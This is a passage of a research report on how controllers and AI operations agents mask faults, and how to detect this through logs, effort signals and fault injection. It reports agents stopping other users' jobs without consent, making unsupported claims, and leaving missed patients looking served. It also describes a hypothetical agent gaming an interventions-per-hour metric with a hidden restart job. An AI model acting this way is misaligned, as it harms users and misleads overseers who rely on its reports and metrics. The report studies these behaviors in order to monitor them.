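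Some agents compensate too little. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave open models a temporary error that called for a retry. Five of the six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size) retried in at most 37% of cases. Putting the error and some advice in a new message raised success on tasks with explicit errors by 10 to 14 percentage points, but made no measurable difference on another set of tasks that included silently corrupted data. This is expected, because software can't add advice about an error it hasn't detected.

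### Do larger models cope better?

In these experiments, model size helped less than how the system was built. Iannillo and colleagues found that when tools failed, a model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its normal score than one with 20 billion. The larger model also finished slightly fewer runs (91.1% against 95.6%), though that difference could be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues found that switching to a different model rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to a flat workflow rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. Under faults, the flat workflow succeeded 53% of the time, compared with about 3% for the two alternatives, a chain and a hierarchy. Its advantage came mostly from cases in which an agent could still get the missing evidence by another route, which engineers would call redundancy.

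Size did matter among the smallest models. In *OperAItor*, the plant stopped in 13 of 20 scenarios with a 3-billion-parameter model and no validator, compared with seven for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. But most of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the results don't establish how well the strongest models handle broken tools.

### What the chemical-plant studies measure

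*OperAItor* tests AI agents in the same job as a plant's human supervisors. The simulated plant has a reactor, a distillation column and eight ordinary controllers. Each scenario has one to three faults, such as a failed pump or a blocked vent. An agent can change set points, reduce the feed, start a spare pump or operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. In the main comparison, three of the four models cut this to between five and eight.

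Besides stops, the study measures money, rejected proposals, tokens and decision time. Without an agent, faults cost the plant about $399,000, but $360,000 of that was a fixed charge of $20,000 per stop, so the financial score is mostly another count of stops.

The benchmark has no repair commands, and each fault disappears at a set time. An agent succeeds if it keeps the plant running until then. Starting a spare pump is redundancy, reducing the feed is graceful degradation, and most of the other options are compensation. The benchmark is a fair test of whether agents can keep a faulty plant running, but it can't show whether they would choose repair over compensation.

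The main results also don't show how much reserve an agent left. One of the validators calculates something similar, the plant's distance from its nearest shutdown limit, on a scale where 1 is normal operation and 0 is the limit. It rejects any action that would lower this figure by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing. Reporting the same figure at the end of every run would have distinguished agents that left the plant well within its limits from agents that only just avoided a shutdown.

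In one scenario that shows displacement, the vent that releases hydrogen from the reactor gradually lost capacity. Without an agent, the plant stopped after about 178 minutes because liquid had overfilled the column's reboiler. Two versions of the agent kept the plant running past that point by repeatedly cutting the feed and changing the pressure target. But this upset the balance between the reactor and the column, and the plant stopped when the reflux drum ran low, at about 237 minutes with one version and 246 with the other. By then the vent was working again. An evaluator who checked only the reactor when the vent recovered might have recorded a success.

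The agents were better at diagnosing faults than at proposing remedies. When the monitoring system first confirmed a fault, a simple rule-based method ranked a true cause first in 14 of the 20 scenarios, and two language models did so in 15 and 18. But in repeated trials of some difficult scenarios, models kept proposing to pump more liquid out of a drum that was already draining, even when they had the relevant information.

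The study ran each combination only once and paused the simulated plant while the agent made each decision. The pause matters because the slowest combination averaged 405 seconds per decision, and the plant stops about 414 seconds after the column's reflux pump fails.

### Teams of agents

Large systems may have many agents, each responsible for one part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both.

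The teams' programs tended to miss more patients than the single agent's. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's detection rate was 59 percentage points lower, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two least capable. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behavior in a team on one task is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in a team on another.

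To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues used a language model to label the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, discover harm, or try to fix the harm they found. Averaged across models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. Adjusting for whether anybody had tested the program reduced the difference to 18 points, adjusting for discovery reduced it to 17, and adjusting for an attempted fix reduced it to 4. Most of the gap was therefore associated with what agents did after noticing a problem. These associations don't establish cause, and the labelling model had access to each run's final result, which may have biased its labels. The association was also weaker on the news task.

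Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write a shared safety document. The agents were building software, not compensating for a fault, but the same habit would matter in a running service. Nobody looks for displaced stress if each agent keeps its own part normal and treats the rest as somebody else's job.

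*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) shows displacement itself. It compares giving each user a separate agent with having one agent serve everyone, when the users must share something scarce. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams of agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

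Agents using GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall than runs of the same scenario without it. An evaluator who looked only at the overall score would therefore have preferred the agents that interfered, even though some users lost their work.

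In another setting, agents had to find urgent appointments in a full clinic. Sonnet 5's agents sometimes missed a patient's deadline despite having all the facts from one call. In 53% of these cases, they had offered an alternative, such as a waiting list or self-care advice. In a log of answered calls, these patients would appear to have been served. Clearer instructions raised success from 65% to 92%, so the lower rate was not a fixed limit of the model.

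Agents that share a model may also all react the same way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to choose between two services, one of which had just recovered. A shared record of a success at the recovered service brought agents back to it, but sometimes all nine chose it and left the other idle.

### Will agents mask more than fixed controllers?

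The argument that they will has five premises:

1. Operators want agents to restore readings quickly.
2. An agent has more ways to restore a reading than a fixed controller has.
3. Many of those ways leave the cause in place and are quicker than a repair.
4. No single variable records the effort.
5. The agent's own account doesn't reliably fill that gap.

If all five are true, more faults will persist behind normal readings.

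The demand for speed is clear from the marketing. AWS promises to start investigating as soon as an alert arrives, to restore the application quickly to "optimal performance". Product documentation describes the wider choice of actions, and the figures on tokens and tool calls support the claim about effort.

The evidence on whether agents' own accounts are accurate is mixed. Paliskara and colleagues had teams of Claude agents arrange group orders and bookings, and found unsupported claims about people in more than half of the runs. However, another model identified those claims, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones. Agents' reports on a broken server may or may not be more accurate.

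The argument depends on the premise about quick fixes, which has the least support. Killing a process or restarting a program can leave the cause of a problem in place, but none of these experiments offered an agent both a quick workaround and a slower repair and counted how often it chose each.

Agents can, however, do things that no fixed controller can. A valve controller never cleans a fouled surface or reports that it is compensating more. A language model can at least attempt the running commentary that Norman wanted from automation. Agents can also find causes, as the diagnoses in *OperAItor* show, and in software they can often write the repair. But explanations may help less than one would hope. Woods reports a study in which an AI's explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and machines.

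A simple example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a system has 100 faults a year. Its fixed controllers absorb 30 of them, which nobody notices, and the other 70 set off alerts that lead engineers to make repairs. The operator then adds an agent, which handles 50 of those 70 by itself. The number of hidden faults stays at 30 if the agent repairs all 50, but rises to 60 if it repairs only 20 and masks the other 30.

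An agent that waits for alerts therefore can't reduce the number of hidden faults in this example, however good its repairs are, because the original 30 never set off an alert. To do better than the fixed controllers, it has to look for the faults they hide. The monitoring system in *OperAItor* makes this possible because it tracks the outputs of the eight controllers as well as the plant's readings. Microsoft's agent can also run scheduled checks, which could find hidden faults if someone sets them up to look at control effort.

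The example is unfair to agents because it assumes that engineers repair every fault that reaches them. An engineer who gets an alert at 2 AM may well restart the server and go back to bed. If engineers already work around 40 of the 70 faults, the system has 70 hidden faults before the agent is added, and an agent that repairs 20 of its 50 might not make things any worse.

Nobody appears to have published the production figures that would settle the matter. Microsoft reports total incidents and hours saved, but not the share of incidents in which the agent removed the cause, the number of side changes it left behind, how often it altered an alert, or how engineers performed on the same measures. The easiest first step would be to count how many of the 35,000 mitigated incidents recurred with the same cause.

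## Detecting masked stress from the signals of a running system

An operator could count recurring incidents from existing logs, without intervening in the system, and could gather much of the other evidence of masked stress in the same way. Compensation leaves traces in the control effort, in the readings of individual units and in the errors that occur when one component uses another. It may also affect how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances.

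### Control effort at equal demand

The most direct method is to compare a system's control effort with the effort it used to need for the same amount of work. For the reactor with the fouled cooling valve, an evaluator would divide the percentage valve opening by the reactor's heat output, counting normal output as 1. The ratio stays at 40 when higher output opens the clean valve to 44%, but it rises to 44 when two months of fouling open the valve to the same point. The evaluator needs logs of effort and demand, and a record from when the system was sound.

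The choice of that earlier period can determine whether an evaluator detects the deterioration. Suppose an alarm sounds when the ratio has risen by 15%. It sounds before the end of month 3 if the ratio is compared with its value for the clean valve. But if each month is compared with the one before, the baseline already reflects earlier deterioration, and the alarm never sounds because even the last and largest monthly rise is only 12.5%.

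Small shifts can also get lost in noise. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart deals with this by adding them up:

*C* today = max(0, *C* yesterday + *x* − *μ* − *k*),

where *x* is the day's reading, *μ* is its normal average and *k* is a small allowance that stops ordinary noise from building up. Take a valve whose daily readings scatter around 40% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a fault that raises the average by 1 point. An alarm on any single reading above 46% would need about 160 days, on average, to catch the fault. A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm at 16 would need about 29 days. Both would give roughly one false alarm every two years, if the readings are independent and normally distributed.

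In *Fault detection using CUSUM based techniques with application to the Tennessee Eastman*, Bin Shams, Budman and Duever tried CUSUM charts on three faults in the simulated plant that earlier methods had consistently missed. One was a step change in feed temperature. The reactor stayed at its target temperature while the flow of cooling water shifted only slightly, and a CUSUM of that flow revealed the fault after 127 hours on average. A similar chart, designed to detect changes in variability, found a sticking condenser valve after 41 hours. A fault that lasts less than the detection delay would probably go undetected.

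Retuning the sticking valve's controller let Bin Shams and colleagues detect the fault sooner, but it also made the valve move more, which would have worn it faster. They also had to work out in advance which variable each fault would affect. A combined CUSUM of all the plant's measurements missed all three faults. Merging only the three chosen sums into one chart worked, but the average time to detect random variation in the feed temperature rose from 8 hours to 276.

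### Distance to saturation

A given rise in effort is more urgent when the system has little spare capacity. An evaluator should measure spare capacity at peak load, because average effort, like other aggregate indicators, can hide the peaks. A boiler that averages 40 minutes of firing an hour may fire continuously from five to eight every morning. Evaluators can easily log how many minutes a day a system spends at its limit, and this number can rise while the average still looks comfortable.

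Evaluators can use ordinary swings in demand to help estimate the reserve. If production varies between 90% and 110% of normal in month 6, the fouled valve moves between about 51% and 63% open. Extending a line through those points puts the valve fully open at 175% of normal production, compared with 250% for a clean valve. This estimate covers only extra production, and it extends far beyond the range the evaluator has observed. The same method would have failed for the worn boiler that cut out at half its rated firing time.

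Forecasting the date of saturation is harder, since extending the trend in effort as a straight line can badly overstate the time left. Forecasting the loss of capability, here the heat removed per point of opening, works better if the forecast is updated regularly. The alarm can then be set according to how long a repair takes. If cleaning takes six weeks to arrange, an alarm ten weeks before saturation, when the fouled valve is about 78% open, leaves some margin.

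### Readings split by unit, customer and time

Splitting a reading can expose a badly served minority, like the ten customers among 1,000, and it can also help locate the fault. In Microsoft's Azure cloud, a customer's program reaches its virtual disk on storage servers across a network. When the disk fails, the cause could be in the computer, the network or the storage. *Deepview* describes a system that pools data on individual disk failures from across the cloud. It uses Lasso regression, a statistical method weighted toward explanations involving few components, and then tests whether the evidence against each suspected component is strong enough. After Microsoft deployed the system, unclassified failures fell from tens of thousands to several hundred, and the time to detect incidents fell to under ten minutes. The system also uncovered gray failures in storage.

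This approach needs a record of which units handled each request, and it fails if the groups are unrelated to the fault. Splitting the data into many small groups also produces false alarms. A service with 1,000 customers has 24,000 hourly readings a day, so a test that wrongly flags one reading in 1,000 would raise about 24 false alarms a day. If those errors are independent, requiring the same customer to be flagged for three hours in a row would remove almost all of them. When splitting by time, evaluators need to compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks, because reserves tend to run low at the daily peak.

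### Reports from a component's clients

Programs that run into a gray failure in another component often retry or use a stored answer instead of reporting the error. Huang, Guo and colleagues built a system called Panorama to collect these missing reports (*Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection*).

Panorama's analysis tool reads a program's source code, finds the places where one component calls another, and inserts instructions that report errors and successes. Panorama then shares the reports between machines that use the same component. It summarises each observer's recent reports separately for each kind of operation and takes a majority vote, so that one faulty observer can't cause a healthy component to be marked unhealthy.

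The developers reproduced 15 real gray failures in four widely used data systems. Panorama detected all of them within seven seconds. Three other kinds of failure detector together caught only one within five minutes. During 25 hours of normal operation, 0.08% of Panorama's 797,219 verdicts were "unhealthy", all in the first 22 seconds, while the system was starting up. The extra reporting slowed the systems by less than 3%.

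The results are impressive, but all 15 failures severely disrupted the service, so the clients had plenty of errors to report. A component that answers slowly but within the time limit would be a harder test. Panorama's most useful property for finding masked stress is that it can report an error even if the client then recovers and no user notices.

Queues can hide faults from Panorama. In one of the 15 failures, a corrupted packet stopped the part of a server that processed requests, but other parts kept adding requests to its queue and recording each one as a success. An early version of Panorama therefore missed the fault. Huang and colleagues solved this by treating such a success as provisional until there is evidence that the request has finished. Overloaded observers can also cause errors. A single overloaded observer could not change Panorama's verdict, but when many were overloaded,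 Panorama wrongly reported the healthy server they were all using as faulty.

*Live Forensics for Distributed Storage Systems* (2019) points out that neither Panorama nor Deepview tries to distinguish a broken component from an overloaded one. An evaluator needs to know which it is, because replacing a healthy server doesn't relieve an overload.

### Critical slowing down

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, a threshold beyond which they shift abruptly to another state. Researchers call this *critical slowing down*. Similarly, a nudged marble takes longer to roll back to the centre of a bowl as the bowl gets flatter.

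Near its resting point, such a system approximately follows

d*x* = −*αx* d*t* + *σ* d*W*,

where *x* is the distance from the resting point, *α* is the recovery rate and the last term represents random nudges of strength *σ*. The variance of *x* is then *σ*²/(2*α*), and the correlation between two readings a time Δ apart is *e*^(−*α*Δ). If the recovery rate halves, the variance doubles. A correlation of 0.37 rises to 0.61. An evaluator can therefore look for both changes in an ordinary record of readings, without knowing much about how the system works.

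The warning tends to come late. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, analyse the standard type of tipping point, in which the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold, so the rate halves only when three-quarters of the distance has gone. They also show that an unrelated source of variation can hide the signal until the system is very close to tipping. If nine-tenths of the initial variance comes from that source, total variance has risen by only 10% when three-quarters of the distance has gone, and it doubles only when less than 1% is left.

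A system can approach saturation without recovering more slowly. With the window shut, the thermostat in the heated room corrects a brief draught as quickly at −20°C outside as at 0°C, provided the boiler has enough firing time left. At −30°C, it cannot correct the draught. The fouled valve does slow recovery, because the controller's corrections weaken as deposits build up. An evaluator therefore has to know which kind of limit a system is approaching before drawing conclusions from a steady recovery rate.

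Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, found that common indicators can have high rates of missed and false warnings even under favourable assumptions. A sudden shock or a rapid change can push a system over the threshold with no gradual trend to detect. They also criticise a popular test for rising trends because it assumes independent data, but the data come from overlapping time windows that reuse the same readings. With enough data, the test will give a significant result even when there is no warning signal.

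Looking back only at systems that collapsed makes the indicators seem more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows this with simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point. Some collapsed by chance, and those runs tended to have the expected warning patterns. An evaluator who tests an indicator only on incident reports could make the same mistake, so the test should also include systems that survived.

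Hive temperature is a controlled variable, which honeybees hold near 35°C in summer. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, analysed ten hives in northern Italy, five that collapsed after a mite infestation and five that beekeepers had treated and that survived. In several hives the temperature stayed stable while the colony weakened. The table gives the area under the curve, for which 0.5 is no better than chance.

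| Trend in hive temperature | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising correlation between successive readings | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The falling mean, the simplest of the three signals, did best, though ten hives are too few for precise figures. But it eventually gave a warning in all ten hives, including the five that survived, with the threshold that Proverbio and colleagues chose for the 20-minute readings. In their simulations, one year of data never produced a lasting, statistically significant warning, and the signals took about 1,600 days to emerge.

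Other studies had better results. *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* (2013) reports that in power grid models, correlation rose early enough to be useful in only a few variables, but the variance of voltages near customers consistently increased with load. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) found that about 78% of students with early signals in their maths practice later had a major change in their grades. Many apparent false alarms therefore preceded real shifts, although the signals didn't show whether a student would improve or decline.

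The review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) concludes that the classical indicators are often unreliable for forecasting and that similar signals can appear without a tipping point. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) recommends combining several measures, because slower recovery and closeness to escape are different properties. Slower recovery gives an evaluator reason to investigate, but normal recovery is weak evidence that a system has plenty of reserve.

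### What to log when AI agents run the system

An AI agent has no single effort variable like a valve opening, so an evaluator needs several counts.

| Log | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Interventions per hour, with the demand at the time | More work to keep the same reading |
| Retries, separate from first attempts | Failures that users don't see |
| Overrides of ordinary controllers or safety checks | Places where normal control no longer copes |
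| Changed thresholds and targets, with the old values | Readings that improved only because the standard moved |
| Fallbacks used, with start and end times | Backups that have become permanent |
| Spare capacity consumed and restored | A reserve that doesn't refill between faults |
| Human corrections, with the minutes they took | Work that has moved to staff |

Each entry should also identify the suspected cause, so an evaluator can count how often it recurs. For the program with the memory leak, the log would show the restarts doubling after the new release. The systems the agent acts on should also keep their own records, since an agent's log may lack actions that took effect, as Xu's crash experiments showed.

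The useful effort signal and the likely place of displaced stress depend on the system:

| System | Indicator | Matching effort signal | Where stress may have gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | Success rate | Retries per request, restarts, spare servers in use | Slow answers for a few customers, shared databases, on-call engineers |
| Cooling plant | Temperature of the chilled water | Valve opening and pump speed per unit of heat removed | Worn pumps and compressors, rooms at the end of the pipe |
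| Power grid | Voltage, or the size of oscillations | Share of nearby reactive power in use, lines and capacitors switched in | Generators near their limits, voltage elsewhere on the grid |

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a recent example for the grid row. Before it, two large oscillations spread across the European grid, and Spanish operators responded by reducing exports to France and switching in 11 transmission lines. According to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), the extra lines helped damp the oscillations but worsened the excessive voltage in Spain, which was a root cause of the blackout. An evaluator who watched only the oscillations would have seen the operators succeed. The stress was displaced but not fully masked, because a voltmeter in the right place would have shown the voltage rise.

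The grid in Spain needed reserves that could absorb reactive power, whereas the city in the earlier voltage-collapse example needed reserves that could supply it. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) lists the causes that the European expert panel identified, including ineffective voltage control, manual switching of equipment that absorbs reactive power, and limited observability.

### Hard work or a hidden fault?

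High effort is also what successful control looks like. A valve at 70% may be hiding a fault or simply doing its job on a busy day. The evaluator can often tell by looking at effort together with capability, meaning how much each unit of effort achieves and how much effort is available, and with the trend in both. Here are three cooling valves, all 70% open and all holding the reactor on target:

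| Plant | Heat output | Heat removed per point of opening | Change over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 175% of normal | 2.5% of normal output | None |
| Fouled | 100% | 1.4% | Down from 2.5% |
| Fitted with a small valve | 100% | 1.4% | None |

The busy plant has no hidden fault, and its valve will close again when production falls. The fouled plant has a hidden fault that will get worse. The third plant has the same reserve as the fouled one today but is likely to keep it. Effort alone can't distinguish any of these plants. Capability distinguishes the busy plant from the other two, and the trend distinguishes those two from each other.

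This reasoning fails when the log contains no healthy period for comparison. If a builder had installed a normal valve wrongly on the first day, its record would look exactly like that of the small valve. An evaluator could look at similar plants or the design documents, but the plant's own history would not help. A fault that appeared suddenly and then stayed constant also has a flat trend once the healthy period has dropped out of the log.

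Unmeasured demand causes the opposite error. If the raw material changes and gives off more heat per tonne, an evaluator who measures demand in tonnes will see that each tonne needs more cooling and may suspect fouling. Effort, capability and trend also don't show whether a service is vulnerable to a retry storm, because the number of attempts the software allows is in its settings, not in its signals.

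### False alarms and figures that people learn to keep low

A plant might have 200 control loops and test each one weekly for unusual effort. If 1% of tests give a false alarm, staff get about 104 false alarms a year. If there are also five masked faults that year and the tests find them all, fewer than one alarm in 20 is real, so operators would soon have good reason to ignore the alarms.

Raising the thresholds isn't a complete answer. Huang and colleagues recount an AWS outage in October 2012 that began with a hidden memory leak. AWS monitored memory use, but the monitor raised no alarm because of "the difficulty in setting accurate alarms for a dynamic system". It is better to put most cases of unusual effort on a list that an engineer reviews each week, and to sound an alarm only when the system is forecast to saturate in about the time a repair would take. Reviewing the list still takes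 time, but it doesn't interrupt an operator who is dealing with something else.

An effort figure can also lose its value once people or agents have a reason to keep it low. Suppose a manager judges an agent by its interventions per hour. The agent could create a scheduled job that restarts the leaking program every eight hours. Its interventions would fall to zero, but the leak and the restarts would continue. An engineer might create the same job for good reasons, so the job doesn't prove an attempt to deceive. Operators could also stop recording small manual adjustments, or a team could disable retries and leave users to try again themselves.

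Counting changes where they take effect helps, because a program can log each of its restarts no matter what ordered it. Measuring the cause directly is better still, since restarting a program more often doesn't reduce its memory growth per hour of running. Managers should also avoid rewarding low effort for its own sake, because an agent that works hard to keep a hospital's cooling on during a heatwave is doing what they want.

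### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. This voluntary guidance covers AI in the computer systems that control physical equipment in places such as power stations and waterworks.

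Several recommendations would help an evaluator look for masked stress. Owners should log the inputs and outputs of AI components, identifying the AI separately from human users and other machines. They should also set safe operating limits, and thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. From these logs, an evaluator could calculate interventions per hour and perhaps count the fallbacks used.

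But CISA doesn't ask owners to measure control effort, reserve or time to saturation. It recommends performance indicators for the AI's effectiveness and lets owners choose which ones to use. In its worked example, an AI system predicts when a generator will need maintenance, and the measures of success are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness. All three are outcomes that could improve for a while if the owner postponed maintenance the generator needed. The nearest thing to a reserve in the example is a rule that data collection must not use more than 80% of the network's bandwidth.

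CISA's guidance warns that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to further mistakes, and it advises owners to compare the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur. It also warns that staff may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. Both problems can shift stress onto people, but CISA proposes no measure of operators' workload.

This document gives outside evaluators no right of access. CISA recommends regular audits, but for security audits it lets owners rely on proof that the vendor has done them. It also encourages owners to demand details of embedded AI from their suppliers and to put audit terms in cloud contracts. Those measures give information to the owner, so an independent evaluator would still need the owner's permission, a contract or a separate legal power. The technical obstacle is smaller. CISA prefers designs that send data out of the control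 network without letting outsiders connect to it, and an owner could send an evaluator the effort logs the same way.

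## Detecting masked stress by injecting faults

A running system's logs show how it coped with past faults, but an evaluator may need to know how it would cope with one that has not happened yet. *Fault injection* tests this by deliberately introducing a fault and observing how the system responds. *Chaos engineering* is fault injection on live or realistic distributed systems. Netflix popularized it in the early 2010s with a program that randomly shut down the company's servers during working hours.

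### The steady-state hypothesis

Engineers begin a chaos experiment by choosing an output figure that is normally steady or predictable. Netflix used the number of videos customers started each second. The engineers then predict that the figure will keep to its normal pattern during a fault, a prediction called the *steady-state hypothesis*. To test it, they inject the fault into some of the traffic and leave the rest alone. The system passes if the figure is the same in both groups.

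An output figure is a sensible pass criterion because it reflects what customers care about, but the system passes whether compensation used almost none of the reserve or nearly all of it.

Suppose somebody tests the heated room on a 10°C day by opening the window. A healthy boiler keeps the room at 20°C by firing for 27 minutes an hour instead of 12. The worn boiler that cuts out after 30 minutes also passes, because it needs only 27. With the window open, however, the healthy boiler could hold 20°C until the outside air fell to about −2°C, and the worn one only until about 9°C. The pass proves that compensation worked once, against that fault and in that weather, but doesn't show where the load went or how much reserve is left.

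Some experiments on live systems have revealed dependence that normal operation hid. Google's 2016 book on site reliability engineering describes an internal service called Chubby, which failed so rarely that other teams built their own services as if it never would. Google began shutting Chubby down on purpose in any quarter when it had exceeded its reliability target, which exposed those services soon after their teams had come to depend on it. Netflix engineers reported in 2016 that about 200 automated experiments on the request that loads the company's app had found five potential failures, one of which required a combination of faults. The peak-load test at Twitter exposed an overload that ordinary traffic had not triggered. The steady-state hypothesis was enough to find all these problems because the output degraded, but masked stress is harder to find because the output stays normal.

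### What a pass can mean

In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo injected faults into OpenStack, open-source software for running a cloud. In each of 122 runs, they altered one function in its computing service, Nova, or its storage service, Cinder. Some alterations came from a fixed catalogue of rules and others from two language models trained on real bugs. A test program then created a virtual machine, attached a disk, wrote data to it, read the data back and deleted everything. The researchers checked the replies that the program received, whether the machine and disk worked, the warnings in the logs, and whether the altered code had run.

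| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| The altered code never ran | 6 |
| The code ran, and no check found a failure | 51 |
| The reply reported success, but the machine or disk did not work properly | 14 |
| A check of the machine or disk failed first, and an error message came later | 22 |
| An immediate error or crash | 29 |

An evaluator who relied only on the replies would have passed 71 runs, and one in five of those passes would have been wrong. For example, one of the language models altered the code so that OpenStack reported a disk as attached when nobody could use it, and only the attempt to write and read data exposed the fault.

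Of the other 57 passes, six had no fault to compensate for. In the remaining 51, OpenStack may have absorbed the error, the alteration may have affected something the test program didn't use, or the new code may have been equivalent to the old. De Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish these explanations with their experiment. Cinder showed no failure in 35 of 56 runs, against 22 of 66 for Nova, which they attribute to Cinder's handling of errors. Cinder may be sturdier, or it may just be better at hiding faults. A record of how much extra work each service did would help to decide which.

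The study used an old release of OpenStack and a single test program, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere.

### Faults that cross layers

*Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies three generations of AI training computers that detect and repair many of their own faults. It divides each platform into four layers: the hardware, the firmware that reads its sensors, the management software that diagnoses faults, and the orchestration software that takes machines out of service and returns them. Of 72,550 repair tickets on the oldest platform, 49% involved more than one layer. Tickets that spanned all four layers took an average of 36.5 days to resolve, compared with 5.5 days for single-layer tickets.

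Kulkarni and colleagues then mapped the paths by which a fault in one part can affect another and compared the map with the existing test plans. The oldest platform's 233 tests exercised 7 of 34 paths, the next platform's 459 tests exercised 7 of 29, and the newest platform's 384 tests exercised 5 of 20. Adding tests hardly improved coverage because they all checked whether the management software detected a failed part, and none followed a fault through the firmware or into the automatic repair.

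Their planning method chooses each new test to cover paths that earlier tests missed. In simulation, it covered every path on the two newer platforms with 12 and 9 tests. Tests chosen at random from the same list of cross-layer faults typically needed 14 and 11, so most of the improvement comes from following faults across layers rather than from how the tests are chosen. The oldest platform's map may also contain false links, because it connects two parts if repair tickets often mention them together, which may be a coincidence.

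Kulkarni and colleagues carried out four of the planned tests on real hardware:

| Injected fault | What happened |
|---|---|
| Errors on a network card, too few for the firmware to log | The firmware reported nothing, but a separate health check noticed the rising error count |
| A fault in a circuit-board controller | Sensors disappeared, and no alarm sounded because the health check tested only sensors that gave readings |
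| Signals of a coolant leak and an overheating processor, sent together | The management software recommended two separate repairs |
| A temperature threshold set too low in the firmware | The management software accepted a false report of dangerous heat without comparing it with the actual temperature |

The missing sensors are the most worrying result for an evaluator, because a dashboard that leaves out missing readings would show only normal ones. The combined test is weaker than it sounds, because Kulkarni and colleagues sent two warning signals to the software without spilling any coolant. They therefore tested how the platform reports a cooling failure, not how well it handles one.

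### Four stronger designs

An evaluator can get more from a fault-injection test by changing how it runs:

| Design | What it adds to a pass | In the heated room |
|---|---|---|
| Record the effort and the load on each unit | What the compensation cost and where the stress went | Log the firing time and the temperature of every room |
| Switch the compensation off or cap it | How large an effect it was hiding | Open the window and hold the boiler at its usual firing time |
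| Raise the dose until the output gives way | How much reserve was left | Open the window wider until the room cools |
| Combine two faults | Whether both draw on the same reserve | Open the window while one of two boilers is off |

Recording effort is the easiest change, because it needs no extra runs. It can also reveal extra time or work far from the fault. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed one model call by a second in a team of software-writing agents, and the whole job took 48 seconds longer on average. The median increase was only 14 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for much of the average. Some of the difference may also be chance, because such agents rarely do a job the same way twice.

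Capping the compensation is gentler than switching it off, and shows how much of it was necessary. If an agent that normally makes 95 changes an hour keeps the service running just as well with 50, nearly half of its changes were not helping.

Of these designs, only raising the dose measures the reserve directly. The vacuum-chamber experiments did this by increasing the suction until volunteers felt faint. The evaluator has to decide in advance what counts as failure and hold each dose long enough to see its full effect. Small steps are safer because many systems go from coping to failing within a narrow range of doses. A service pushed above its hidden capacity might not recover when the dose ends, so operators also need a tested way to turn traffic away.

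With 50 possible faults there are 1,225 pairs, and an evaluator can't test them all. The most useful pairs to test are those where, according to the effort logs, the system compensates for both faults with the same spare servers, network link or staff.

### A worked evaluation

Suppose an AI agent operates an online service that receives a million requests an hour. An evaluator makes one storage server drop some of its replies for an hour, once with the agent on and once with it off. The evaluator also records an hour without the fault in each condition.

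| Measurement | Without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, agent active | 99.95% | 99.94% |
| Success rate, agent off | 99.95% | 97.20% |
| Agent's actions per hour | 12 | 95 |
| Spare capacity, agent active | 40% | 9% |

The service passes under the steady-state hypothesis. The fault lowers the success rate by 0.01 percentage points with the agent active and by 2.75 with it off, so the agent masks a drop of 2.74 points, or about 27,400 failed requests an hour. Without the fault, the success rate is the same with the agent on or off, which suggests that switching the agent off for an hour does no harm by itself.

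Failures tend to come in bursts, so chance might explain the rise from 500 to 600 failures with the agent active, but it could not plausibly explain the difference between 600 and 28,000. A busier hour or a slightly different fault could also distort the comparison, so the evaluator should repeat the runs in a different order.

The evaluator may also conclude that the system used most of its spare capacity to pass. Without the fault, the servers are 60% busy, and traffic could grow by two-thirds before they were full. With the fault, they are 91% busy, and traffic could grow by only about 10%. If the service gets 15% more requests on Monday mornings, the same fault would probably cause visible failures then.

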